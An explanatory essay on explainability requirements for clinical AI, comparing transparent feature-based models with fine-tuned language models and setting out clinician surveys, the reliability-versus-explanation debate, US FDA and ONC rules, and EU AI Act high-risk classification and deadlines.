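# Explainability requirements for AI in clinical medicine, and whether transparent feature-based models meet them more easily

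## Feature pipelines, fine-tuned models and the argument between them

Explainability requirements for clinical AI are demands from doctors, patients and regulators that software which diagnoses patients, estimates their risks or suggests treatment come with an explanation of how it reached its output. In the European Union, some of these demands are now law through the AI Act, a general regulation on artificial intelligence that dates from 2024 and was amended in 2026. The demands became pressing because much of the newer software consists of neural networks with millions or billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and nobody can tell from those numbers why a patient got a particular result. Many developers conclude that a system built from named clinical facts and a short formula already provides most of the explanation. Whether they are right depends on what the law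 requires and on how doctors behave when they are given reasons for an output.

### One prediction, two systems

One example task is to estimate, from the record that staff write at admission, the chance that a patient will die in hospital. A hypothetical patient is a woman of 81 with pneumonia, low blood pressure and confusion, whose admission note fills two pages.

One way to do it is a feature pipeline, in which software turns the record into named variables that a doctor would recognise, such as age, blood pressure, mental state and kidney disease, and a model simple enough to read combines them. The doctor gets a short table. The woman's age adds a certain amount to the risk, her blood pressure adds more, her confusion more again, and the total corresponds to a risk of, say, 24%. If the doctor knows from the family that she has had dementia for years and is no more confused than usual,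 he can see which row is misleading and what the total would be without it. Working tools look much like this. *Pre-AF 13* (2026) is a score for the risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, whose developers mined its variables from Russian-language hospital records. Their web page shows how much each risk factor contributed to a patient's score.

The other way is a fine-tuned model. Developers take a large neural network already trained on general text and train it further on thousands of admission notes, each labelled with whether the patient survived. The model takes in the whole two-page note and outputs 24%, and the screen may show nothing else. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (Kang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI in dementia care, describes a doctor in this position, with a patient who has memory problems and a program that gives an 85% risk of Alzheimer's disease. Depression,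 sleep apnoea or an undisclosed history of drinking could still be causing the symptoms, and the number doesn't help the doctor assess any of them.

Some developers display the parts of the input that most influenced a model's output. Lyu, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *A Multimodal Transformer*, predicted in-hospital death from notes and structured data, and marked the words in the note that mattered most to the prediction. For the woman with pneumonia, such a display might mark "confused" and "hypotensive", and perhaps also "son at bedside". The doctor would then have some idea where the prediction came from, but would not know how the network used those words or why the son should matter.

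Fine-tuned models can be influenced by features of a note that aren't clinical evidence. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) examines models fine-tuned on discharge notes to predict death within thirty days of leaving hospital. The researchers found components inside these models that responded to formatting or to traces left when a hospital removes patients' identities. Suppressing these components corrected a false alarm on a real note and left the clinical evidence in place.

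K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *ClinStructor*, built something close to both systems to predict death among patients in intensive care. They took 1,000 admission notes, half of them from patients who died, and prompted a large language model to propose twenty questions per note, such as "what is the patient's age?", whose answers might help to predict death. After merging duplicates they kept fifty. The same model then answered all fifty for every patient from the note alone, and 40 to 50% of the answers were "N/A" because the note didn't contain the information. For comparison they fine-tuned models directly on the raw notes. A reviewer can inspect the fifty questions and remove any that seem unsuitable. It is much harder to do this with raw notes, which contain phrases that give the outcome away, such as "the patient has passed away", and details of race or gender that a hospital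 may not want in the calculation.

ClinStructor is only partly a feature pipeline, however, because its last step feeds the fifty answers into another fine-tuned language model. K and colleagues acknowledge that a user can tell which features went into a prediction but not how each affected it. *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* (Yu, Dippel and colleagues, 2025) has a similar limitation. It started from 75 named variables in the records of 30,021 Swedish patients with heart failure, and its best predictions of death within a year came from boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees to give a score between 0 and 1. So named inputs don't guarantee a readable calculation, and a system needs both to give the doctor the short table.

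### The vocabulary, and who uses it how

Transparency is how much information about a system (its purpose, data, workings, performance and limits) is available to the people who use or check it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards institute NIST is revising, defines it in much the same way and extends it from the training data to who decided to deploy the system and when. The fine-tuned model could be quite transparent to a hospital in this sense. Its maker might publish where the training notes came from, the error rate in each age group and the known failures, and still nobody could tell the doctor why the woman with pneumonia got 24%.

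An interpretable model supplies what is missing there, because its structure lets a person see how inputs produce the output. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), also from NIST, describes such a model as its own explanation and gives decision trees and regression formulas as common cases. One test in machine learning is simulatability. According to *Complying with the EU AI Act* (Seifi, Sukianto and colleagues, 2025), a model passes if a person with the inputs and parameters could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The short table passes easily. For scores intended for clinical guidelines, *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) also requires that staff be able to carry out the procedure reliably under real working conditions.

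A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces after training. The highlighted words in the admission note are an example. Many of these methods work by running the model on inputs and recording its outputs, without access to its internals.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall, while a local one describes why it gave a particular output for one patient. Phillips and colleagues use logistic regression to show that one model can provide both. Logistic regression multiplies each variable by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The weights explain the model globally, and the weights multiplied by one patient's values explain that patient's result. SHAP and LIME, the best-known post-hoc methods, explain one prediction at a time, and *From Latent Biomarkers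 to Clinical Rules* (2026) describes this as a drawback when a hospital needs the same auditable logic across many patients.

Finally, faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed, rather than merely sounding plausible. Phillips and colleagues use a near-equivalent term, "explanation accuracy", which they distinguish from the accuracy of the decision. A network can correctly predict that a patient will die while the highlighted words misrepresent how it reached that prediction. A faithful explanation may also be useless to its reader, as a printout of every parameter would be. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of AI that analyses tissue slides, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) separate two checks. One is to cover up the highlighted region and see whether the prediction changes, and the other is to ask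 a pathologist whether the region makes medical sense. An explanation may pass either check and fail the other.

Law, medicine and computer science do not keep to these meanings. In NIST's scheme, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability how it made a decision, and interpretability why it made that decision and what the result means to the user. Seifi and colleagues, summarising the machine-learning literature, define interpretable AI as models that people can understand as they stand, and explainable AI as attempts to explain black-box models. These definitions nearly reverse NIST's, since a table of weights is a standard example of interpretability in machine learning, but it shows how the model works, which NIST calls explainability. A doctor who has the table but does not know whether 24% is high for her ward would still lack full interpretability by NIST's definition.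 NIST (2021) had earlier drawn on experimental psychology to argue that explainability and interpretability are distinct requirements. Seifi and colleagues concede that neither word has a standard definition and that some authors treat them as synonyms.

The meaning of "transparency" also varies. Some researchers cited by Seifi and colleagues treat simulatability as a level of transparency, which makes transparency a property of the model rather than of the information about it. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, and its Canadian and British counterparts apply the term to information about a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic. A device could therefore be transparent under their definition even if nobody can state its logic. According to MedTech Dive, they reserve "explainability" for a device that can describe the logic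 behind its output. The AI Act makes explainability part of transparency. The commentary *Transparency Obligations* quotes Recital 27, from the Act's explanatory preamble, which defines transparency as development and use that allow "appropriate traceability and explainability" and inform deployers of what the system can and cannot do. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes deployers as those who use a system professionally, which here usually means the hospital, and providers as those who develop it, or have it developed, and place it on the market.

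Medical writers also use these terms in different ways. Innani and colleagues say a deep network that outlines cell nuclei on a slide can count as interpretable because a pathologist can check the outlines by eye, but a machine-learning text would treat the same network as a standard black box. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), a proposal for Britain's health service, lists documentation of training data and logs of fine-tuning settings under the "global" explainability of a language model. Phillips and colleagues would expect a global explanation to approximate the model's behaviour, which a log of settings does not do. Innani and colleagues think this confusion makes it harder to decide how much explainability evidence is enough for regulatory approval.

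### The case for the pipeline

The developers' argument, laid out in full, has five premises:

1. The law requires that a clinician be able to interpret an AI system's output.
2. A feature pipeline shows how its output arises.
3. An opaque fine-tuned model does not, and post-hoc explanation does not repair this.
4. Choosing the pipeline costs little accuracy.
5. Seeing the reasons leads to better clinical use of the output.

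Therefore a feature pipeline meets transparency duties more easily than a fine-tuned model does.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to establish the legal point. Premises 4 and 5 are for people who accept that point but still prefer the network. A hospital might reasonably accept an opaque model that saved more lives, or see little sense in paying for explanations that don't change patient care.

Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) argue in *ACT* that decision trees directly support the requirements of frameworks such as the AI Act because users can trace each decision through explicit rules. These frameworks emphasise that AI decisions in high-stakes settings must be explainable and subject to human oversight. The researchers argue that post-hoc methods often miss the model's true reasoning, "offering limited guarantees for auditability, consistency or regulatory compliance". Ordinary decision trees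 cannot take in free text, so they built one in which a language model answers a yes-or-no question at each branch. In their worked example, a few such questions classify a patient's description of symptoms as "tuberculosis" or "not tuberculosis". Anyone who disputes the result can challenge a particular answer on the path. On text benchmarks, the tree matched or beat methods that prompt a language model for the answer.

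Kang and colleagues argue that logistic regression gives doctors readable coefficients with confidence intervals, which show how strongly a sign is associated with an outcome, while a black-box model gives them a prediction and no new understanding of the disease. They call post-hoc explanation a false promise because it can produce plausible but misleading rationales and may increase automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. They prefer hybrids of statistical learning and expert-written rules, a wider family than the feature pipeline, but their complaint against opaque models is the same.

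Other papers supply individual premises of the argument. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) states premise 1 strongly, saying the AI Act "mandates" that systems in critical sectors provide clear, understandable and verifiable explanations. *Recital 72*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is softer, saying that high-risk systems, the category to which the Act's main duties apply, should be designed so that deployers can understand how they work.

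The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the authority usually cited for premise 3. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* summarises her view that a post-hoc explanation is always approximate and may not represent the model's actual reasoning, so people should prefer models that need none for high-stakes decisions. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026), which studies a model that sorts medical abstracts into diagnostic categories, adds that two post-hoc explanations of the same output may contradict each other. A practitioner cannot easily tell which to believe, because there is no true explanation to compare them against.

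K and colleagues give figures for premise 4. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their best models on the fifty answers reached 0.860 and 0.869, depending on which language model extracted the answers, compared with 0.889 and 0.882 for the best models on raw notes. They consider the loss modest and justified by the control gained. Phillips and colleagues report that Rudin goes further, arguing that in many cases interpretability need not reduce accuracy at all.

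Premise 5 rests partly on accountability. Kang and colleagues point out that clinicians take final responsibility for a diagnosis or treatment, and that they will not be able to defend it to the patient, to colleagues or in court if they cannot understand how the system arrived at it.

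## Why clinicians, patients and regulators ask for explanations

People want explanations for several reasons, including to defend a decision afterwards. A doctor may want to know whether the output on her screen is wrong, and a hospital may want to know whether the model is sound. A patient may want to know what he is agreeing to, or why an insurer has refused to pay for it. The word "explanation" covers all of these, but each requires different information, and some of it has nothing to do with how a model reached a particular output. This limits the developers' argument, because a feature pipeline's readable calculation helps only when somebody needs to read it.

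### Five purposes and what each one needs

The most immediate purpose of an explanation is to catch an error in one patient's case. For example, an intensive care alarm might warn that a child is about to have a cardiac arrest when the doctor at the bedside suspects nothing. If the screen shows that the alarm comes mostly from a sudden fall in blood oxygen, she can check whether the sensor has slipped off the child's finger. The documentation might give the false alarm rate, such as one in five, but not whether this alarm is false. She needs a faithful local explanation, because if the alarm really came from something else, refitting the sensor would falsely reassure her.

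Finding a flaw in the whole model is usually a job for developers, regulators or a hospital's safety committee, who can often do it without any explanation. If developers trained a program for spotting skin cancer mostly on photographs of pale skin, a description of the training data would give a buyer reason to worry, and separate error rates for darker skin would show whether the program performs worse on it. But such tests find only the flaws that somebody thought to test for. They also miss misleading patterns present in both the training and test data, such as the one that led a well-known pneumonia model to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. A global explanation can help there, because a reader may notice a rule that makes no medical sense.

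Informed consent requires much less. Suppose a man with early prostate cancer is choosing between surgery and regular monitoring, and a program has estimated a low chance that the cancer will spread. He should know that software produced the estimate, how often such estimates are right for men like him, what his other options are, and whether his doctor agrees. Surgeons quote complication rates on the same basis, and few patients ask how statisticians calculated them. He may well ask why his own risk is low, and his doctor can answer better with an explanation of that particular estimate, but he could make a reasonable choice without one.

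General information about an AI system, such as its average accuracy, hardly helps someone contesting a decision. WISeR, a pilot scheme in six states, uses AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, will pay for a treatment. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the software in Texas approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after review by clinical staff, so the reviewers reversed more than half of the cases that the software had not approved. A patient whose request is not approved needs to know which condition it supposedly failed, so that his doctor can send the missing scan or point out the mistake. He also needs reasons that he can dispute, and he cannot dispute the weight that a network gave to a word such as "chronic".

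Assigning responsibility after harm depends mostly on records. Suppose a patient dies of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, after a program rated her as low-risk, and her family sues. The court will want to know whether the manufacturer trained the program on poor data, whether the hospital used it on patients it was never meant for, and whether the doctor overlooked obvious signs. The court can learn much of this from documents about the training data and intended use, and from a log of the program's inputs and outputs and the doctor's response. A local explanation adds evidence about what the doctor could have known, which may count against the doctor. If the screen showed that the score left out an alarming blood result, the doctor has less of an excuse than one who saw only the score.

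### What clinicians and patients say they want

Kang and colleagues trace medical software that explains its reasoning back to MYCIN, a 1970s program that identified the bacteria causing an infection, recommended antibiotics and gave its reasons. Researchers took much longer to ask clinicians what kind of explanations they wanted. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues say they were among the first to ask before a tool was in use, in *What Clinicians Want* (2019).

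Researchers interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care staff considered an unexpected cardiac arrest alarm, and the emergency staff considered a patient who seems generally well but whom a model has ranked as high-risk. The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. All ten wanted to see the clinically relevant features behind a prediction and check them against accepted practice. They expected this information both for the individual patient and for the patient population as a whole. One junior clinician said that a number without an explanation would still be usable but would count for less in the final decision.

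That nearly describes the short table, and Tonekaboni and colleagues note that nobody thinks simple rule-based scores need a separate explanation. But the clinicians also made requests that a table of weights does not meet. They wanted to know how certain each prediction was, and suggested reporting only the very certain ones because they already had too many alarms. They wanted to know what information the model lacked, such as part of a patient's history. They would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it fell short. Some liked explanations based on similar past patients, which many researchers favour, for working out a diagnosis but not under time pressure.

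Some of the clinicians' trust came from experience rather than explanations. They kept using a tool if it was repeatedly right about their own patients, and over time they gained "a sense of when it's working and when it's limited". The group was small and already familiar with machine learning, and the tools they discussed were hypothetical. The interviews also took place before language models could write a fluent justification for almost anything.

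Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, included that newer kind of explanation. They fine-tuned a language model to predict death in hospital from intensive-care admission notes, much like the network that gave the woman with pneumonia her 24%, and explained its outputs in four ways:

- LIME, which removes or alters words in the note, observes how the prediction changes, and highlights the words that mattered.
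- Attention highlights, which mark the words that received the most weight inside the network.
- The three most similar past patients with the same outcome as the predicted one.
- A written rationale, for which GPT-4 received the note and the prediction and gave the main reasons for and against it.

They then showed examples to 32 American clinicians, of whom about four in five were nurses and only three were doctors. Fifteen preferred the written rationale and twelve preferred LIME. Nobody put the attention highlights first, and 21 participants complained that the highlighted words, which included "of" and "with", had little to do with the outcome. Showing similar patients came last for use in real care, although participants were more inclined to say that it increased their trust than to say so of either kind of highlighting.

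The popularity of the written rationale is a problem for anyone who wants explanations to help catch errors. GPT-4 could not see the workings of the network that made the prediction, so it wrote what a knowledgeable colleague might say after reading the same note and hearing the result. If the network had reacted to a quirk of formatting, the rationale would still have been about blood pressure and age. The attention highlights were the only explanation that came directly from the predicting network, and clinicians found them the least reasonable of the four and the hardest to understand. Attention weights may not be a good guide to what a network relies on, but a highlighted "of" is at least a reason to question the model.

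The participants could not have noticed much of this, because Hou and Wang had checked beforehand that none of the examples contained obvious mistakes. Their survey measures which explanations clinicians find clear and sensible when nothing is badly wrong. The rationales did well by that measure. Participants thought the rationales would help them talk to patients and relatives, and one said that highlighting saves time but a rationale gives fuller reasoning when there is time to read it. Others asked for confidence levels, as the Toronto clinicians had, or for links to treatment protocols.

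Clinicians also want help deciding what to do next. Kang and colleagues ask what a doctor should do when a tool reports a 70% likelihood of dementia and shows which features produced it. She cannot tell from the list of features whether to start treatment or order a brain scan to confirm the diagnosis. A feature pipeline has this problem as much as a neural network does. The clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ Voice* thought well of AI tools in general, but worried about how they would fit into the working day and affect relations with patients. The researchers concluded that training clinicians in AI would be crucial.

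Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) brought patients and staff together in six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals, described in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*. The panel of 31 included eleven health professionals, four patients, two people representing carers and parents, and three medical students, along with software developers and administrators. The organisers did not define transparency at the start, and collected 275 statements about what participants liked, feared and wanted to know. Almost half of those who answered the opening questionnaire had never heard of AI transparency, though nearly all rated it important.

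In the second workshop, participants sorted possible measures into essential, useful and accessory. Most (84%) called it essential that a human can review an automated decision. An account of the factors that determined the output, documentation of the training data and a statement of the model's confidence came next, at 68% each. Only 24% thought it essential to explain how the model works in general, so participants cared much more about the reasons for a particular result. Human review is not itself an explanation, but reviewers have little to assess if they see only a number.

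Bjelogrlic and colleagues also asked how much transparency people would need before they accepted a given use, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average, taken over eighteen measures, rose as the software came closer to deciding the patient's care:

| Use of the software | Minimum transparency required (1–10) |
|---|---|
| Chatbot giving the public information about symptoms | 6.54 |
| Tool summarising documents for clinicians | 7.18 |
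| Deciding who is seen first (triage) | 7.44 |
| Proposing a diagnosis | 7.68 |
| Recommending treatment | 7.71 |

More than half of the increase comes between the first two rows. The difference between diagnosis and treatment is negligible, given that individual answers typically varied by two to four points. Demand for the determining factors in particular was highest for triage, at 9.0. This may be because people see triage as a decision they might want to dispute, but Bjelogrlic and colleagues did not test this.

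The workshops also give some reason to doubt that training would change what people ask for. Participants rated the same uses again after a briefing of up to twenty minutes on black-box models, interpretable models and the limits of post-hoc explanation, and their average requirements moved by no more than a quarter of a point. The researchers acknowledge that a longer course might have had more effect. They describe all their figures as signals from one group of volunteers at one hospital, and note that stated requirements are not the same as behaviour.

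The panel rejected a proposal to record the AI's involvement in a patient's prescription or care plan, the sort of record a court would want when deciding who was responsible for an injury. Support for access to a human contact also weakened for the most serious uses, because people doubted that a hospital could provide it.

### The case for proven accuracy instead

People may ask for explanations that do them little good. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He observed that doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood in people with bipolar disorder. Doctors use these drugs because careful studies show that they work.

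London's second point is that explanations in medicine are often wrong. A plausible account of how a treatment works can lead doctors to use one that is useless or dangerous, and only testing reveals the mistake. For example, doctors used to give certain drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people recovering from a heart attack, reasoning that irregular beats led to sudden death. They stopped after a large trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. London concluded that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, explaining how a result comes about can matter less than showing that it is reliable. For software, this means requiring proof of accuracy on a specific task, limiting the software to that task, and not reducing its accuracy to make it more readable. He also warned that users may mistake the associations in a readable model for causes.

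In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that reliably gives correct results, whether or not anyone can follow the process. Evidence of reliability can come from checking and validating the software, testing how it copes with changed conditions, its record of success and failure, and expert knowledge. They doubt that transparency can provide this justification, because any method that makes an algorithm transparent needs a justification of its own. They limit their claim to belief, and say that a doctor with a trustworthy result must still deliberate about what she ought to do, with the patient's interests in mind.

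The main reply to the comparison with drugs is that a trial does not show whether a particular output is mistaken. If a diagnostic program is right in ninety cases out of a hundred, that is a good reason to use it, but it does not help the doctor identify the ten errors. With many drugs, she also can't tell in advance which patients they will fail, but she can watch what happens. If a blood-pressure tablet doesn't lower a patient's blood pressure, she changes it. A wrong diagnosis may give no such signal until the harm is done, so she needs some way to question the output before she acts on it.

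Those who agree with London can answer part of this. Developers could publish accuracy for narrower groups of patients, and the program could show a confidence level for each prediction. Neither measure requires an explanation, but both depend on the record being right. A well-tested model can still overestimate the risk of the woman of 81, with high confidence, because her record does not mention her long-standing dementia. Her doctor can correct for that only if the screen shows that confusion contributed to the result. Explanations are most valuable in cases like this, where a person has information that the software lacks.

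Software is also less stable than a drug. A tablet has the same composition in every hospital, but the output of a model that reads notes depends on how local staff write them. If a hospital changes its admission template, a network that passed its trial may start to behave differently. Reliabilists would reasonably say that this calls for continued testing rather than explanation. Still, a single trial cannot establish that software is reliable, as it often can for a drug.

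How far London is right therefore depends on the purpose of the explanation. His comparison with aspirin works well for informed consent, since patients agree to treatments that nobody can fully explain. It is much less relevant to a patient whom an insurer has refused, because he wants a reason he can challenge, and the system's average accuracy doesn't give him one. London's critics have the better argument in principle about catching errors, but it assumes that doctors spot more mistakes when they see reasons, and experiments on that have given mixed results.

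### What US regulators ask for

In December 2016 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, so that it does not need FDA review before sale. To qualify, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. Finally, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out, the developer must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it.

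In the United States, Congress in effect let clinicians' own checks of a software recommendation replace the regulator's review. Explanation serves the same purpose in regulation as at the bedside: it lets a professional catch a bad recommendation before acting on it. If a developer cannot provide such an explanation, the software may still reach the market as a device, but the developer has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective, often by comparing it with a device already on sale. An opaque model is therefore legal, but it loses the exemption from device regulation.

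The wording concerns the developer's intent and does not require evidence that clinicians actually review anything. The exemption covers only software for professionals. The FDA's guidance on it, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. The exemption also excludes software that analyses images or signals, so a program that reads X-rays cannot qualify, however good its explanations are.

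The "basis" of a recommendation has been difficult to define. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA recommended a plain-language summary of the software's logic or methods, the data its developers relied on and the results of clinical studies. It also wanted the software to show relevant patient information, including missing or unexpected values. Most of this is documentation, and a developer could write much of it for a neural network. The FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* nevertheless complained that the disclosure requirements seemed "virtually impossible to meet". Developers could not tell how much they had to disclose for a clinician to check an output, or how to disclose it without giving away trade secrets.

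Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. The revised version is still current as of December 2026. Guidance describes how the agency reads the law, and the four conditions in the statute have not changed. The main revision concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Previously, according to Hooper Lundy, software could qualify only if it offered a list of treatment options. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter note that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate".

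This change makes the explanation more important, because a doctor who receives one drug instead of a list of three can accept it without comparing options. The main safeguard left is her ability to see why the software chose it. A feature pipeline has an advantage here, since its table shows the patient's values and how much each contributed to the result. But a readable calculation helps only with the review condition, and a pipeline that fails any of the other conditions still counts as a device.

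The second American rule dealt with documentation, and the government is about to abolish it. It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but certified products support care in more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. The department wanted clinical users to have a consistent set of basic facts about the algorithms in these products so they could judge whether each one was fair, valid and safe.

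From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give its users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic, these covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation and performance, and plans for maintenance and monitoring. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The attributes describe a tool as a whole and would not show a doctor why a particular patient triggered an alert. A fine-tuned network could meet the requirement as easily as a short score, provided its developer kept good records.

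ONC proposed removing the requirement, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The same proposal would have abolished 34 of the 60 certification criteria, but the final rule, released on 26 October 2026, cuts only 14, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still abolishes the source attributes and the duty to manage risks. The requirement remains in force until the change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

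Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC justified the removal by saying that clinicians rarely opened this information during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the information was chiefly for people who buy software and oversee its safety, not for doctors treating patients. This objection is strong. Low use at the bedside shows that the documentation does not help doctors catch errors in individual patients, but a safety committee may still need it to look for flaws in a model or decide whether to buy one.

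ONC's appeal to the FDA also leaves a gap, because many predictive tools inside record systems fall outside the FDA's device review. For those tools, Nonalgorithmic argues, only the discrimination rule will remain at federal level. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires similar information for high-risk systems. An American hospital that wants to know what data a tool was trained on, or how its developer will monitor it, will have to make the purchase contract cover it.

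## Which medical AI systems the EU AI Act treats as high-risk, and from when

A European hospital will have a legal right to much of this information, but only for software that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use, regardless of whether a doctor can follow the calculation. A program sold to estimate whether the 81-year-old woman will survive her pneumonia is high-risk whether it adds up a short table or runs a network with billions of parameters.

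A very simple pipeline might still fall outside the Act because it does not count as AI. The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate an output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. This would exclude a score whose points a committee of doctors chose. Logistic regression is harder to classify because it learns its weights from data, yet the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some uses of it as basic data processing. A pipeline that uses a language model to extract variables from notes, as K and colleagues' did, is clearly covered.

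### Two routes into the category

The first route to high-risk status is Article 6(1) of the Act, read with Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the AI must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Two of the listed laws are the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests on samples such as blood and tissue. Under both, the outside assessor is a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the work.

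Whether a device needs a notified body depends on its risk class. The MDR has four main classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, and manufacturers of most class I devices can certify the product themselves. Rule 11 of the MDR puts software in class IIa if it provides information used to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is also in IIa or IIb. All other software is in class I, which includes little clinical AI because clinical AI usually informs decisions about patients. Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices are automatically high-risk.

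The term "safety component" matters mostly for AI built into equipment, such as the AI in robot-assisted surgery that the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives as an example. In 2026 the EU narrowed the term, so a function that only assists users or improves performance no longer makes a system high-risk unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A feature that helps a technician schedule scans could therefore avoid high-risk status, but the change doesn't help a program that predicts death or detects tumours, because the program is itself the device.

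The second route is Annex III, a list of uses that count as high-risk whether or not the software is a medical device. It includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", software that ranks emergency calls, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A European equivalent of WISeR, the American scheme for approving treatments in advance, would probably fall into the last category. The Act exempts Annex III systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk, but it never exempts systems that profile individuals. EU data protection law counts predictions about a person's health as profiling, so a tool that scores each patient's urgency is very unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

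### Six examples

Article 6 also required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of high-risk and other systems, but it missed that date. Such guidelines do not bind the courts, and a manufacturer can classify most clinical software from the wording of the Act and the MDR.

| System | Route into the high-risk category | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert sold to hospitals | Annex I, as a device in class IIa or above | 2 August 2028 |
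| Program that detects tumours on scans | Annex I, as a device in class IIa or above | 2 August 2028 |
| Fertility app in class I | None | No high-risk duties |
| Risk model that a hospital builds for its own use | Probably none, unless Annex III lists the use | No high-risk duties, with the same exception |
| Emergency triage tool | Annex III, and usually Annex I as well | 2 December 2027 under Annex III |
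| General chatbot that a doctor consults about a diagnosis | None, unless someone supplies it for that purpose | No high-risk duties |

The first two examples are straightforward. A missed case of sepsis can kill, so the sepsis alert may well belong in class IIb or III, but the same duties apply under the Act from class IIa upwards. The class I example, an app that works out a woman's fertile days to help her conceive, comes from European guidance on medical software.

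It is less clear whether a model that a hospital builds for itself is high-risk. Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a health institution make devices for its own patients without a notified body, provided that it keeps the device in-house, manages quality properly and can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets the need. If no law requires an outside assessment, the model does not meet the second condition of Article 6(1). A hospital could therefore fine-tune a language model on its own admission notes and use it on the wards without the duties for high-risk systems, while a company selling a ten-line score for the same purpose would have those duties, assuming that the score counts as AI. Triage tools are an exception, because Annex III applies to them regardless of who built them.

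A triage tool sold for emergency departments usually qualifies as high-risk by both routes, which have different start dates. Its manufacturer would be safest preparing for the earlier date.

Under the MDR, software is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, and the companies behind general chatbots typically tell users not to rely on them for diagnosis. A doctor who enters a patient's symptoms into a chatbot does not make it a medical device, even if she uses it as she would a certified diagnostic program. But a company that builds a diagnostic product on the same model and sells it to clinics has made a device. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk also takes on the provider's responsibilities. A hospital that officially adopted a general chatbot for emergency triage could become its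 provider in this way.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

Under the 2024 Act, the high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws, because the standards and guidance that companies needed were not ready. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission wanted the start to depend on when these became available. On 7 May 2026, Parliament and the Council of the EU agreed on fixed dates instead.

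Parliament approved the amended text on 16 June. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Act's high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product-safety laws. Most AI-enabled devices fall under the later date, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. Until then, the device regulations still apply to them, but the high-risk duties do not.

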